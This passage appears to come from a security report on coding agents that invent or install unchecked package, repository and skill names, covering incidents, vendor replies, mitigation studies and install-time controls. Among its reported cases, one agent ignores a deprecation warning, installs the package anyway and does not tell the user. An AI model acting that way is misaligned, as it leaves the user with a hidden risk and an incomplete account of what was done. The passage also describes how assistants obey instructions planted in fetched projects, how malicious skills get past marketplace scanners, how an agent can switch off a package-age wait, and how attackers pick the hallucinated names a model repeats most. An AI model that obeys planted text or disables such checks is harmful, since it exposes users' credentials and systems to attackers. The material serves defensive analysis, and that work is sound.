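Agents have installed unchecked code outside the laboratory. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes researchers who traced installations on company networks to agents including Claude, Codex and Hermes by using a beacon, which is code that reports back when it runs. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* appears to cover the same research and reports that the researchers found references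 to unclaimed names on 120 domains, in files that websites publish for AI models to read. The agents seem to have copied these names from documentation, so the case is better evidence of the danger of installing code without checking it than of the danger of inventing names.

Agents also rely on memory when the name is real but out of date. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a Glow Labs study of sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to an outside service. In 98% of these sessions, the name seems to have come from the model's training data. In one session, the agent looked up the package and received a warning that it was deprecated, but installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

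### Attacks in the wild

None of these studies documents a real attack through an invented repository or skill name. The nearest cases are tests by researchers, including the npm package that Eriksen claimed before any attacker did.

In the known campaigns, attackers plant malicious copies of existing skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal login details. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports on a campaign that added words such as "improved" to the names of known skills and plug-ins. Researchers at AIR Security found the campaign's malware in 487 public repositories. Copying a popular skill may be easier than predicting what a model will invent, since people can find the copy on their own.

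### What the vendors said

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to model makers, application developers and platforms between February and May 2026. Most of the replies placed the problem outside the vendor's responsibility:

- **GitHub** found no security risk in its platform, because anyone may create a repository under an available name.
- **Cursor** excludes prompt injection from its reward programme, including cases where someone asks the agent to download an untrusted repository.
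- **OpenAI** and **Anthropic** closed the reports because their programmes exclude hallucinations or the content of model responses. Anthropic gave a separate address for research on model behaviour, which had not replied when the researchers wrote their paper.
- **xAI** also referred them to another team, which said it was processing such reports.
- **OpenClaw** treats an installed skill as something the user has chosen to trust.
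- **NanoClaw** replied that the harm stays inside the isolated container in which its agent runs.

Google opened a bug report without promising a fix, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other guardrails. Each refusal is defensible on its own, but together they leave nobody responsible when a model turns an incomplete request into a specific address. OpenClaw, for example, assumes in its reply that the user chose the skill, when the user may have asked for a different one.

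One product, Cursor CLI, improved during the study. With Gemini 3 Flash, its January 2026 version gave a wrong address for the main test project in 65–75% of runs. The April version searched far more often, and its error rate fell to about 6% when it was told directly to download the project, but was still 90% when it was asked to write out the command. Spira and colleagues do not say whether Cursor made the change because of their report.

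ClawHub gave the most detailed reply. It agreed that invented identifiers are a risk, and said it was considering whether to reserve the riskiest names and make assistants look up a skill before installing it. But it argued that registering an invented identifier is not enough for an attack, because ClawHub scans skills and blocks malicious ones. Spira and colleagues did not test this defence, since they uploaded only harmless copies. Other evidence suggests that scanning is unreliable. According to The Hacker News, the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several marketplaces' scanners in under an hour, and ID.nl reports that one skill in the copying campaign had passed three automated checks.

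## How far prompting, retrieval and retraining lower the rate

A scanner can catch a malicious upload only after a model has invented a package name that attackers find worth registering. Developers can also try to make the model invent fewer names by changing its instructions, giving it relevant documents or training it further. Package names are convenient for testing these methods because a program can look each one up in a registry.

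### Three methods on two older models

In a 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tested three methods on Python code generation with two small open models from 2023, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B.

For retrieval, which adds outside information to the prompt, the researchers took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and had a language model write, for each one, five questions it could help answer. After removing duplicates, they had 65,000 statements of the form "Package X could answer questions about Y". Their software then added to each prompt the five statements closest to it in meaning.

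Self-checking meant asking the model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If it labelled one invalid, it was prompted to answer again without that package, up to five times.

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. The researchers took the responses from their main experiment, removed the invented package names and fine-tuned the models on the 560,000 responses that remained. Each example paired a question or a program with a list of real packages.

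The table shows the percentage of named packages that did not exist.

| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Retrieval | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Self-checking | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| All three | 2.4 | 9.3 |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which tends to call every package name valid. Fine-tuning lowered DeepSeek's hallucination rate below that of every commercial model in the study, but it also made the model worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, DeepSeek's share of correct solutions fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. DeepSeek therefore lost about half of its correct solutions; the 26.1% loss given in the paper is in percentage points. One possible reason for the loss is that the training examples taught the model to write lists of packages instead of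 programs.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend retrieval and self-checking as alternatives until someone finds a way to fine-tune that harms code quality less. However, they measured code quality only for fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether retrieval and self-checking also reduce it.

### A later test in four languages

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* covers eight open models, including some newer ones, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 prompts for each of four programming languages, based on descriptions of popular packages. The researchers then asked the models to list packages that would help with each task.

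They also ran a harsher test, in which the prompt told the model to install and use a nonexistent package whose name a language model had invented earlier. The table shows the average percentage of invented names in both tests, calculated from the paper's figures with every model weighted equally.

| | Ordinary: no defence | Ordinary: retrieval | Ordinary: self-checking | False name in prompt: no defence | False name: retrieval | False name: self-checking |
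|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2 | 11.5 | 19.0 | 73.3 | 37.7 | 53.4 |
| JavaScript | 23.4 | **36.1** | 18.1 | 76.2 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| Ruby | 35.1 | 11.7 | 31.9 | 86.3 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| Rust | 38.2 | 13.3 | 33.4 | 57.1 | **63.3** | 54.3 |
| All | 29.7 | 18.1 | 25.6 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 59.9 |

On ordinary prompts, retrieval helped much more than self-checking, except in JavaScript, where retrieval made seven of the eight models worse. The effect of self-checking depended heavily on the model. In Python, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's hallucination rate from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%, although it had helped the same DeepSeek model in 2024.

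Always choosing the most likely token lowered the average hallucination rate to 25.6%, as much as self-checking did, with no extra work. This choice made little difference when the prompt contained a false name. DoLa, a method that compares the model's early and late layers, raised the average rate on ordinary prompts to 38.0%.

The false-name test resembles cases where a user repeats a bad recommendation or an agent has read one in a document. It shows how much of the protection disappears when someone else controls part of the input. It doesn't measure the usual slopsquatting attack, in which the attacker registers a hallucinated name and waits, without needing to influence the prompt.

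The methods also reduced the number of real packages the models named. In Python, that number fell by roughly 12% with retrieval and by almost half with self-checking. Some of the missing names may have been unnecessary, and real packages aren't always useful for the task. Each task came from the description of a real package, and the models named that package only about 23% of the time, on average, across the methods that the researchers scored for usefulness.

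### Asking for an answer only when the model is sure

The simplest measure is to instruct the model to answer only when sure. In the tests described earlier, DeepSeek-V3 still guessed Kalai's birthday despite this instruction, whereas GPT-4o-mini stopped hallucinating in Hintsanen's test but declined one of the ten questions it should have answered. Both tests were tiny, and neither included requests for package names.

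Such an instruction works only if the model is more confident in real names than in invented ones. As with the confidence thresholds discussed earlier, a model that is confidently wrong will still answer. It may be confident about `quibbex+parser` because the name follows a common pattern.

Self-checking gives the model a complete name to judge, which should be easier than producing one. But it can reject many real names when inventions are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 names are invented, and the model judges 80% of both kinds correctly. It catches 4 of the invented names and wrongly rejects 19 of the 95 real ones. If 20 of the names were invented, it would catch 16 and wrongly reject 16. So as models improve and invent fewer names, the same checker rejects more real names for each invention it catches. Asking the model to try again recovers some of the rejected real names, but may also produce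 new inventions.

Results from Rust are less encouraging than the table suggests. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, studied 14 models on 2,794 programming tasks. They conclude that common prompting-stage methods, such as retrieval and self-checking, cannot effectively reduce invented crates (Rust packages). In the eight-model test, retrieval cut the Rust rate by about two-thirds.

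The difference may come from the tasks. Zheng and colleagues looked for crate names inside generated programs, whereas the other researchers asked for a list of packages, so the model could copy the names it had received. When the other researchers asked for complete programs, self-checking increased the number of both invented and real names, and they did not test retrieval on that task. The evidence for both methods is therefore stronger for package lists than for code, where a programmer would normally encounter an invented name.

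Instructions can also make the problem worse. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that third-party instruction files can raise the rate of invented packages.

### Four ways retrieval can fail

**Nothing is retrieved.** An agent may not search, or there may be nothing to find. In Spira and colleagues' tests of Cursor CLI, 99% of the repository addresses were wrong when the agent did not search. For the Quibbex weather station, no search can find a suitable package. The retrieval system from 2024 would still add the five closest statements to the prompt, even if they matched poorly, so the model would get no sign that the search had failed.

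**Retrieval can return the wrong text**, which may explain the JavaScript result. Retrieval raised the average JavaScript rate by 12.7 percentage points, and the rate for Gemma 3 1B rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect the collection of npm packages or the search settings but did not establish the cause. They used one fixed configuration for all models and languages, so better settings might have avoided the problem. The retrieved text still helped when the prompt contained a false name, lowering the JavaScript rate in all eight models.

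**The model doesn't use what it receives.** Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano a tool that reported broken links, and the model often suggested the same links again. Something similar may have happened in the false-name test, where 59% of the names the models gave were invented even though retrieval had supplied information about real packages. Alternatively, the models may have followed the user's instruction without contradicting anything they had retrieved, because a list of suitable packages doesn't show that the one the user asked for is missing from the registry.

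Retrieval can return a source that someone has planted. In every setup of the repository and skill tests by Spira and colleagues, assistants that fetched a planted project obeyed its instructions in at least a third of trials. Netcraft found a simpler case, in which Perplexity's first link for the Wells Fargo login page led to a fake.

How easily an attacker can plant a package depends on which packages the system searches. A new malicious package would not easily get into a collection of the 20,000 most popular ones, but such a collection leaves out the obscure packages users most need help with. The eight-model test drew on whole registries, which anyone can add to. The researchers note that attackers could poison a retrieval system, but in their test the false names were in the prompts, not the retrieved text.

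### Training a model to drop invented names

Fine-tuning on correct answers makes real names more likely, but it doesn't specifically penalise the invented ones. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, do both with a method called adaptive unlearning:

1. The model writes code for a prompt and lists the packages involved.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list. It labels each token as part of a real name, part of an invented name or other text.
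3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the other text close to what the model wrote before.
4. Once a prompt stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = 1.00\,L_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented}} + 1.00\,L_{\text{other}}$$

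The losses for real names and other text are ordinary cross-entropy, as in pretraining. For an invented name, let *r* be the probability that the model now gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is then:

$$L_{\text{invented}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that controls the strength of the suppression. At the start *r* is 1 and the loss is 0.69. As the name becomes less likely, the loss approaches zero and training changes the model less. Gradient ascent, an older method that trains the model to predict unwanted text badly, has no such limit and can destroy related abilities.

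For one prompt about a web framework, the probabilities of two invented package names started high and fell towards zero. The probability of the real package, `uvicorn`, rose from almost zero to almost one.

The researchers trained two 2024 DeepSeek Coder models on 20 Python prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names. The table shows the percentage of invented names and the average score on four programming tests.

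| | 7B: invented | 7B: programming | 16B: invented | 16B: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2 | 67.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2 | 67.0 | 13.8 | 77.4 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6 | 68.6 | 6.1 | 73.2 |

Adaptive unlearning removed 88% of the hallucinations in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one. It avoided the large loss of programming ability that fine-tuning had caused in 2024, although the larger model's programming score fell by about four points. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's hallucination rate with almost no loss of programming ability, so a developer who cares most about code quality might prefer it.

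The test prompts were two rewordings of each training prompt. The result therefore shows that the suppression holds when the wording changes, but not that the models invent fewer packages for new tasks. This difference matters because an attacker can ask about any subject. Training with six rewordings per prompt lowered the rate to 3.9%, from 10.7% without any (12.7% according to another passage in the paper). With ten rewordings, the rate rose to 6.3%.

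*LLM Ghostbusters* presents the changes as concentrated on package names. It measures them with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. In the smaller model, the divergence was 0.08 for code, 1.42 for package recommendations and 0.99 for ordinary instructions. The model's code hardly changed, but its answers to ordinary instructions changed more than the paper's emphasis suggests. The programming tests do not measure whether those answers became worse.

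### An attacker who registers the name first

Adaptive unlearning treats a package name as real if it is in the registry. Suppose a model often recommends `quibbex+parser`, and an attacker registers that name before the developer saves a copy of the package list. The program then labels the name as real, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. The developer gets no warning because the process doesn't distinguish malicious registrations from honest ones.

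*LLM Ghostbusters* calls this weakness oracle poisoning, but the researchers did not test how much the poisoning would change a model. The fine-tuning method from 2024 has the same weakness because it also uses the registry to decide which names to keep.

Churilov found that people registered about 1% of the invented names in his study within six months. If training used similar names, few labels would change. But this average is a poor guide to a deliberate attack, because an attacker would choose the names that a model repeats most often, and a few of those could matter more than hundreds of rare ones.

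*LLM Ghostbusters* recommends using a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such registrations. An older copy might also exclude the attacker's package, but it would lack every package published since, so those would be labeled as invented. Training would suppress useful new packages along with the invented ones.

### What the reductions cost

The table compares how much each method reduces hallucinated package names. The reductions are relative, so a fall from 20% to 10% counts as 50%. The figures come from different models and prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

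| Method | Reduction on non-adversarial prompts | Measured cost | Test with adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | 3–19% in 2024, 14% in the later test | Almost half the real names in Python | 60% of names still invented |
| Retrieval | 24–49% in 2024, 39% in the later test | About 12% of the real names in Python | 59% of names still invented |
| Fine-tuning | 61–84% | 3 to 26 points on HumanEval | None |
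| Adaptive unlearning | 78–88%, on reworded training prompts | From a gain of 2 points to a loss of 4 in programming | None |

Retraining gives the largest reductions, but none of the retrained models was tested against an adversary. Retrieval is easier to update, since a developer can add new packages without changing the model, and it seems to lose fewer real names than self-checking does. Most of the models tested are small or old. A large model that already invents only 4% of its package names has less room to improve, so the same loss of programming ability would be harder to justify.

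An 88% reduction would protect most of the ordinary users who now receive an invented name, but an attacker who needs only a few recurring names could still find them cheaply. Churilov's search cost about 50 cents per invented name, and if the reduction held for the attacker's prompts, the same search would cost about $4 per name.

### Allowing only listed names

Developers can also restrict what the model is able to write. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on a registry's package list being finite. When the software detects an install command, it blocks every token that cannot lead to a name on the list, and it lets the name end only when it matches a listed package in full. In tests on five models, invented names in install commands fell to zero, and each answer took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer.

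This works because the software enforces the list regardless of the model's probabilities, but it does not make the model choose the right package. If the model has already written `getpkg install` for the Quibbex user, the software blocks `quibbex+parser` and the model must name another package from the list, even though none of them reads those logs. Liu and colleagues report no loss on HumanEval, but its short, self-contained problems rarely need outside packages, so that test would miss this kind of error.

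The software also leaves import statements and ordinary text alone. In the 2024 study, install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, so a user could still copy an invented name from elsewhere in an answer. If the list is a plain copy of the registry, an attacker can add a name to it by registering the package.

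## What can serve as a security boundary

Prompting, retrieval and retraining do not eliminate invented names. How much the remaining names matter depends on how many requests people make and who chooses those requests.

### The arithmetic of rare outputs

Suppose a model produces a harmful output with probability *p* on each query, and the queries are independent. The chance that *N* queries all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of getting it at least once is:

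$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

The expected number of harmful outputs is *pN*. For a million queries, the results are:

| Probability per query | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |

With ten million queries, even a rate of 1 in 10 million gives a 63% chance.

An ordinary test is too small to confirm rates this low. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) collected 1,134 programs from six models, using realistic tasks that mostly need well-known libraries. None imported an invented package. Even if the programs were independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 380, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers with no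 invented packages.

Hillah and colleagues also wrote prompts that named obscure or made-up libraries. Of the 600 resulting programs, 244 imported a package that did not exist. This shows how much the rate of such imports depends on who writes the prompts, but it does not measure how often models invent names unprompted, because the prompts supplied the unfamiliar names.

### Why an attacker does better than the average

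Suppose 1 in 100,000 requests to a coding assistant is about Quibbex weather stations, and the model recommends `quibbex+parser` in 22% of its answers to them. Across all requests, the name appears in about two of every million answers. But an attacker who asks only about Quibbex stations has a 92% chance of seeing the name within ten tries.

An attacker can also choose the names that appear most often in the results. In Churilov's data, the 104 names that all five models invented appeared about 26 times each in 199,840 answers, while the other invented names averaged fewer than two. Part of this gap arises because a name must appear at least five times, once per model, to be in the shared group. Still, at that rate, a shared name would appear about 130 times in a million similar requests.

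The formula also assumes that the queries are independent, which is false when many people ask the same question at a temperature near zero. Suppose 1 question in 1,000 always leads to an invented name, and 1,000 people ask the same randomly chosen question. The formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of them receives an invented name. The real chance is 0.1%, but if it happens, all 1,000 people receive the same name. The expected number of people who receive an invented name is one in both cases. An attacker benefits when answers repeat like this, because testing a question once shows what everyone who asks it will get.

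### What a lower rate still achieves

A lower rate protects people who would otherwise receive an invented name, and it can also make an attack unprofitable. At the prices Churilov paid, finding an invented name costs about 50 cents. Suppose an attacker earns an average of $10 from each name. If developers cut the rate of every invented name to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many queries to find one, and each name reaches a tenth as many victims. A name then costs $5 to find and earns $1, so the return on each dollar spent falls a hundredfold, from $20 to 20 cents.

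This works only if retraining removes the names that recur most, since those are the attacker's best. It also works less well against an attacker who wants a single valuable victim, such as a company whose access keys are worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A million queries would cost that attacker about $5,800, although someone at the company would still have to ask a question that produces one of the attacker's names.

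Limiting how many queries a user can make also makes the attack harder, but different models share some hallucinations, so an attacker can search with another company's model or one running on their own computer. ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists query limits as one of four defences against this attack, according to the copy in PromptRiskDB's *Discover LLM Hallucinations*. The other three are filters on the model's output, instructions not to hallucinate and alignment training. None of the four controls what a package can do after someone installs it.

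### How Microsoft defines a boundary

Microsoft publishes criteria for deciding which reported Windows flaws it intends to fix with a security update. The criteria define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. For example, a program in one virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) must not be able to read or change data in another.

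Microsoft uses the term "defense-in-depth" for features that help against a threat but have limitations by design. If someone finds a way around one, Microsoft does not promise a security update.

By this definition, isolation is the only control discussed below that creates a boundary. An approved list of packages is closer to what Microsoft calls a security feature. One such feature in Windows allows only programs permitted by a device's policy to run. Microsoft intends to fix ways around it, except for attacks that misuse a permitted program. An approved list has the same limit, since it can block every unlisted package and still admit a malicious one that somebody approved.

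### Checking a name that an attacker has registered

Suppose an attacker registered `quibbex+parser` three weeks ago. The package reads the weather station's logs correctly, but it also sends the attacker any passwords and access keys it finds. A coding agent now writes the command to install it.

An existence check looks up a package name in the registry. It would have rejected `quibbex+parser` a month ago, but it accepts the name today. TrendAI warns in *Slopsquatting* that such lookups offer "a false sense of security". They still catch unregistered names, and they block few legitimate requests, mainly those for private packages that the public registry doesn't list.

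A package name can also exist and still be the wrong one, even when no attacker registered it. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of hallucinated packages and found all four on PyPI. One belonged to a text-formatting tool, last updated in 2012, that could not do the job in his example.

A reputation check examines information about a package from the registry and other sources. Hillah and colleagues built one that looks for packages registered in the previous 180 days. It gives such a package a 0.40 probability of being a trap if it has only one release, 0.30 if it lists no author, and 0.25 if its summary is missing or only one word long. The researchers based these starting values on experience, not measurements.

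If a package matches several rules, the check uses the highest value. That value never exceeds 0.40, so a system that blocks packages at 0.5 would let every package through. In the test, the check flagged two young packages that the registry lookup had accepted, but both may be legitimate projects. An attacker can avoid all three rules by adding an author, a one-sentence summary and a second release.

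A stricter reputation check would stop more malicious packages, but it would also reject more legitimate packages that are new and little known. Checking against a database of known malware rejects fewer legitimate packages, but it can't identify a malicious one until somebody has reported it.

### Waiting before installing

A minimum package age makes an installer ignore any version published too recently. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, waits one day by default. According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, this helps because security companies usually detect compromised packages early and npm normally removes the affected versions within hours.

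This works well when an attacker adds malware to a popular package, because many people receive it at once and somebody is likely to notice. `quibbex+parser` has had few downloads and is three weeks old, so it passes a limit of one day or even one week unless a scanner or a user has already reported it.

The wait delays legitimate software too. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes a project whose automated checks failed because a package it used indirectly was less than a day old. A package with no older version is unavailable until the wait ends. Fromager, a Python build tool, stops the build with an error in that case, according to its documentation, *Protect Against Supply-Chain Attacks with Release-Age Cooldown*.

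The check also needs a reliable publication date. AWS's *Package version age gating* warns that one date field in its package store sometimes contains the time of the last update instead of the publication date, without indicating which.

An agent that writes its own commands may be able to turn off npm's minimum age. A single option in the install command overrides it, according to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a help page for another package store. An organisation that relies on this wait should therefore enforce it somewhere the agent can't change, such as its own package server.

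### Controls that package managers shipped by late 2026

Package managers have also restricted what a package can do during installation. Until recently, npm automatically ran scripts supplied by the packages it installed. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announces that npm 12 requires the user's permission to run these scripts or to fetch packages from Git repositories or other web addresses. These defaults could have hindered the PhantomRaven packages, which fetched their harmful code from outside npm during installation.

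| Tool | Install scripts | Default wait for new versions |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12, July 2026 | Off unless allowed | None, but users can set one |
| pnpm 11, April 2026 | Off unless allowed | One day |
| Dependabot, July 2026 | Not applicable | Three days, except for security updates |

blog.stephane-robert.info notes that pnpm had turned scripts off by default in January 2025, eighteen months before npm. Dependabot is a GitHub service that proposes package updates, so its wait does not apply when an agent adds a new package.

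Turning off scripts causes problems for some legitimate packages that must compile code on the user's computer during installation. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm now blocks these builds too, until the user allows them.

GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) describes how a package fetched from a Git repository could run code even with scripts disabled, by replacing the Git program that npm used. The new restriction on Git sources closes that route.

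The attacker's code in `quibbex+parser` can stay inactive during installation and steal the passwords when the user's program loads the package to read the logs.

### Approved lists, lockfiles and verified publishers

An approved list blocks `quibbex+parser` unless a reviewer approves it, perhaps because the package reads the logs correctly. The list also blocks every useful package that nobody has reviewed yet.

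The installer must also fetch the approved package from the right registry. If a company uses both a private registry and a public one, an attacker can publish a public package with the same name as one of the company's private packages, and some installers will download the attacker's version. pnpm can record which registry a package must come from, so that it won't accept a copy from another registry.

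A lockfile lists the exact version of every package in a project, with a hash, a short fingerprint of the package's contents. It protects a project from unexpected changes to packages it already uses. If the installer strictly follows the existing lockfile, it won't add `quibbex+parser`. But in normal use, adding the package creates a new lockfile entry with the hash of the attacker's files, so an agent that can edit the lockfile can approve its own choice of package.

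Even the protection for existing packages depends on what the installer does when a hash doesn't match. Before version 11.4, pnpm sometimes reported the mismatch, fetched the package again and replaced the recorded hash with the new one. Kochan explains in *pnpm 11.4* that a mismatch now stops the installation by default.

A verified publisher is an account or automated build process whose identity the registry has checked. Verification helps users tell a project's real releases from an impostor's, but it does not show that the publisher is honest. The attacker can create a real project for `quibbex+parser`, publish it through a verified build process and pass the check. Accepting only certain publishers would stop the attacker, but this is another approved list, and it blocks honest publishers who are not on it.

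Some publisher checks compare a release with earlier ones. For example, pnpm can refuse a new version if the evidence of who published it is weaker than before. This can expose a stolen account, but a package the attacker created has no earlier, better-verified releases to compare against. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* describes a queue in which a package's maintainer must approve each release, but the maintainer of `quibbex+parser` is the attacker, who can approve the release.

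Publisher verification can also fail. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a flaw in npm's system for accepting releases from approved build processes. The affected packages had about 10 million downloads.

### Human confirmation

An agent can ask the user before it installs a package. This works if the user knows which package they need or notices something odd about the name. The Quibbex user doesn't know which package they need, and `quibbex+parser` looks exactly like the one they asked for.

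A better confirmation prompt could show when someone registered the package, who published it and how often people download it. But those facts have the same weaknesses as a reputation check, and the user may approve anyway to get the job done. Confirmation doesn't have to block any legitimate request, but an agent can't work unattended if it has to keep stopping for answers.

Microsoft does not treat the comparable prompt in Windows as a security boundary. Its *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* says that an administrator who tries to make certain changes only has to agree to a warning, and that bypassing this "Consent Prompt" does not count as a vulnerability. A Windows administrator already has the power to make the change, so this example doesn't measure how well people judge packages. It does show why a prompt is weak as the only protection, because the program asking for consent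 may already have all the access it needs.

### Isolation without secrets

The agent could instead install `quibbex+parser` in a temporary virtual machine that contains the weather logs but no passwords or access keys. The attacker's code would still run, but it would find nothing valuable to steal, and deleting the machine afterwards would delete the code too. Unlike the checks above, this protection does not depend on recognising the package as malicious.

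A container separates programs but usually shares the host operating system's core. Microsoft does not consider Windows Server containers a robust security boundary, and recommends containers with virtual-machine isolation when users might attack one another.

TrendAI recommends limiting the machine's internet access to approved registries. This lets the agent download packages but makes it harder for malware to send data out. Malware may still be able to send data through an approved site that accepts uploads. The logs could also be confidential.

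Isolation has less effect once results leave the machine. If the user copies the finished program to their own computer and installs its packages, they also install `quibbex+parser`, which can then search that computer for passwords. A compromised program can also produce false results that people trust elsewhere.

Some tasks can't run in full without private data, a company database or permission to publish software. Developers can give the machine a temporary key with limited permissions, but the attacker's code can do whatever that key allows.

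This table compares the controls when the attacker has already registered the name:

| Control | What it can stop | Does `quibbex+parser` get through? | Legitimate requests it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Names missing from the registry | Yes | Private packages |
| Reputation check | Known malware and suspicious records | Yes, if its record looks normal | Some new or obscure packages |
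| Minimum age | Malware that others discover during the wait | Yes, after the wait | New packages and urgent fixes |
| Strict lockfile | Packages or contents that don't match the file | No, unless someone adds it | Every new package |
| Approved list | Unreviewed packages | No, unless a reviewer approves it | Useful packages awaiting review |
| Verified publisher | Some impostors and stolen accounts | Yes, unless only chosen publishers count | Packages without verification |
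| Human confirmation | Packages the user recognises as wrong | Often, because the name fits | Unattended installations |
| Isolation without secrets | Theft and damage outside the machine | Yes, but with little to steal | Tasks that need private access |

### Fetching only known addresses

Agents also fetch web pages, and the attacker could register a domain instead of a package. Suppose the Quibbex user asks for the station's manual, and the model invents the address `quibbex+manuals.example`. The software around the model could fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that a trusted index contains.

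This rule can stop the request even after the attacker has built a convincing website. The site would pass a link checker, but its address still isn't in the user's message or the index. The software must count only text the user wrote as the user's message. If it also accepts addresses from documents the agent has read, an attacker can plant one there.

For shared platforms, the index must list the account and project names as well as the domain, and the software must match all three. GitHub hosts both the real `zorb+sync` repository and any copy an attacker creates under another account, so approving all of GitHub would approve both. If the user gives only the project's name, the agent must look up the full address in the index instead of guessing the owner.

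A phishing link still gets through if the user copies it from an email. An index that automatically includes new websites may also add the attacker's. Even a trustworthy source can point to something unsafe, such as the unclaimed package names in companies' files for AI agents. Researchers claimed one of these names and got a large company's coding agent to contact their server, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). A rule about web addresses would have let the agent read the company's file, so the package itself needed a separate check.

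The rule also blocks correct addresses that the model remembers but the index lacks, including new pages and a company's internal sites. The agent can search for another source or ask the user for the address, but either takes longer than using the address it remembers. Fetching pages directly from remembered addresses is part of what makes the agent useful.

### Matching the control to the risk

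Stricter rules stop more attacks but also more useful work, so these controls have the same kind of trade-off as abstention. But developers can apply them at the point where an error would cause harm, without making the model decline more questions. For example, a model can suggest several packages for reading the logs, and the installer can separately control which ones may run.

Let π be the probability that a package is malicious, *B* the benefit of installing an honest one and *H* the harm from a malicious one. If refusing to install it has no other cost, installing is worthwhile when:

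$$(1-\pi)B > \pi H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, as in the earlier example of an obscure package, the user should install the package only if π is below 1%. On an isolated machine with no secrets, the harm might be no greater than the benefit, which would raise the limit to at least 50%. Reputation checks and approved lists help reduce π, while isolation reduces *H*.

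A system can also respond differently at different probabilities. Hillah and colleagues suggest, as an example, sending packages to a person for review above a probability of 0.20 and blocking them automatically above 0.90. The two young packages in their test, which were at 0.30, would go to a reviewer.

Dependabot already varies its default according to risk. Ordinary updates wait three days, but security updates go through immediately. An attacker who compromised a security update could benefit from this exception, but GitHub makes it because delaying a fix would leave users exposed to a known flaw.

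The amount of review work an approved list creates depends on how often people need packages that aren't on it. Suppose a company receives 1,000 install requests, of which 950 are for approved packages, 45 are for legitimate unlisted ones and 5 are for packages an attacker has registered. The 950 are installed at once, and the other 50 requests go to reviewers. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take almost 17 hours. If the reviewers approve all the legitimate packages and recognise four of the five malicious ones, one malicious package is still installed.

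That burden may be reasonable for software that handles customers' payments. Someone who wants to test a package on a few old weather logs could use an isolated machine and skip the review. If the program later needs to run on the company's network, `quibbex+parser` would have to pass the stricter control first, or the agent could write the log reader without an outside package.
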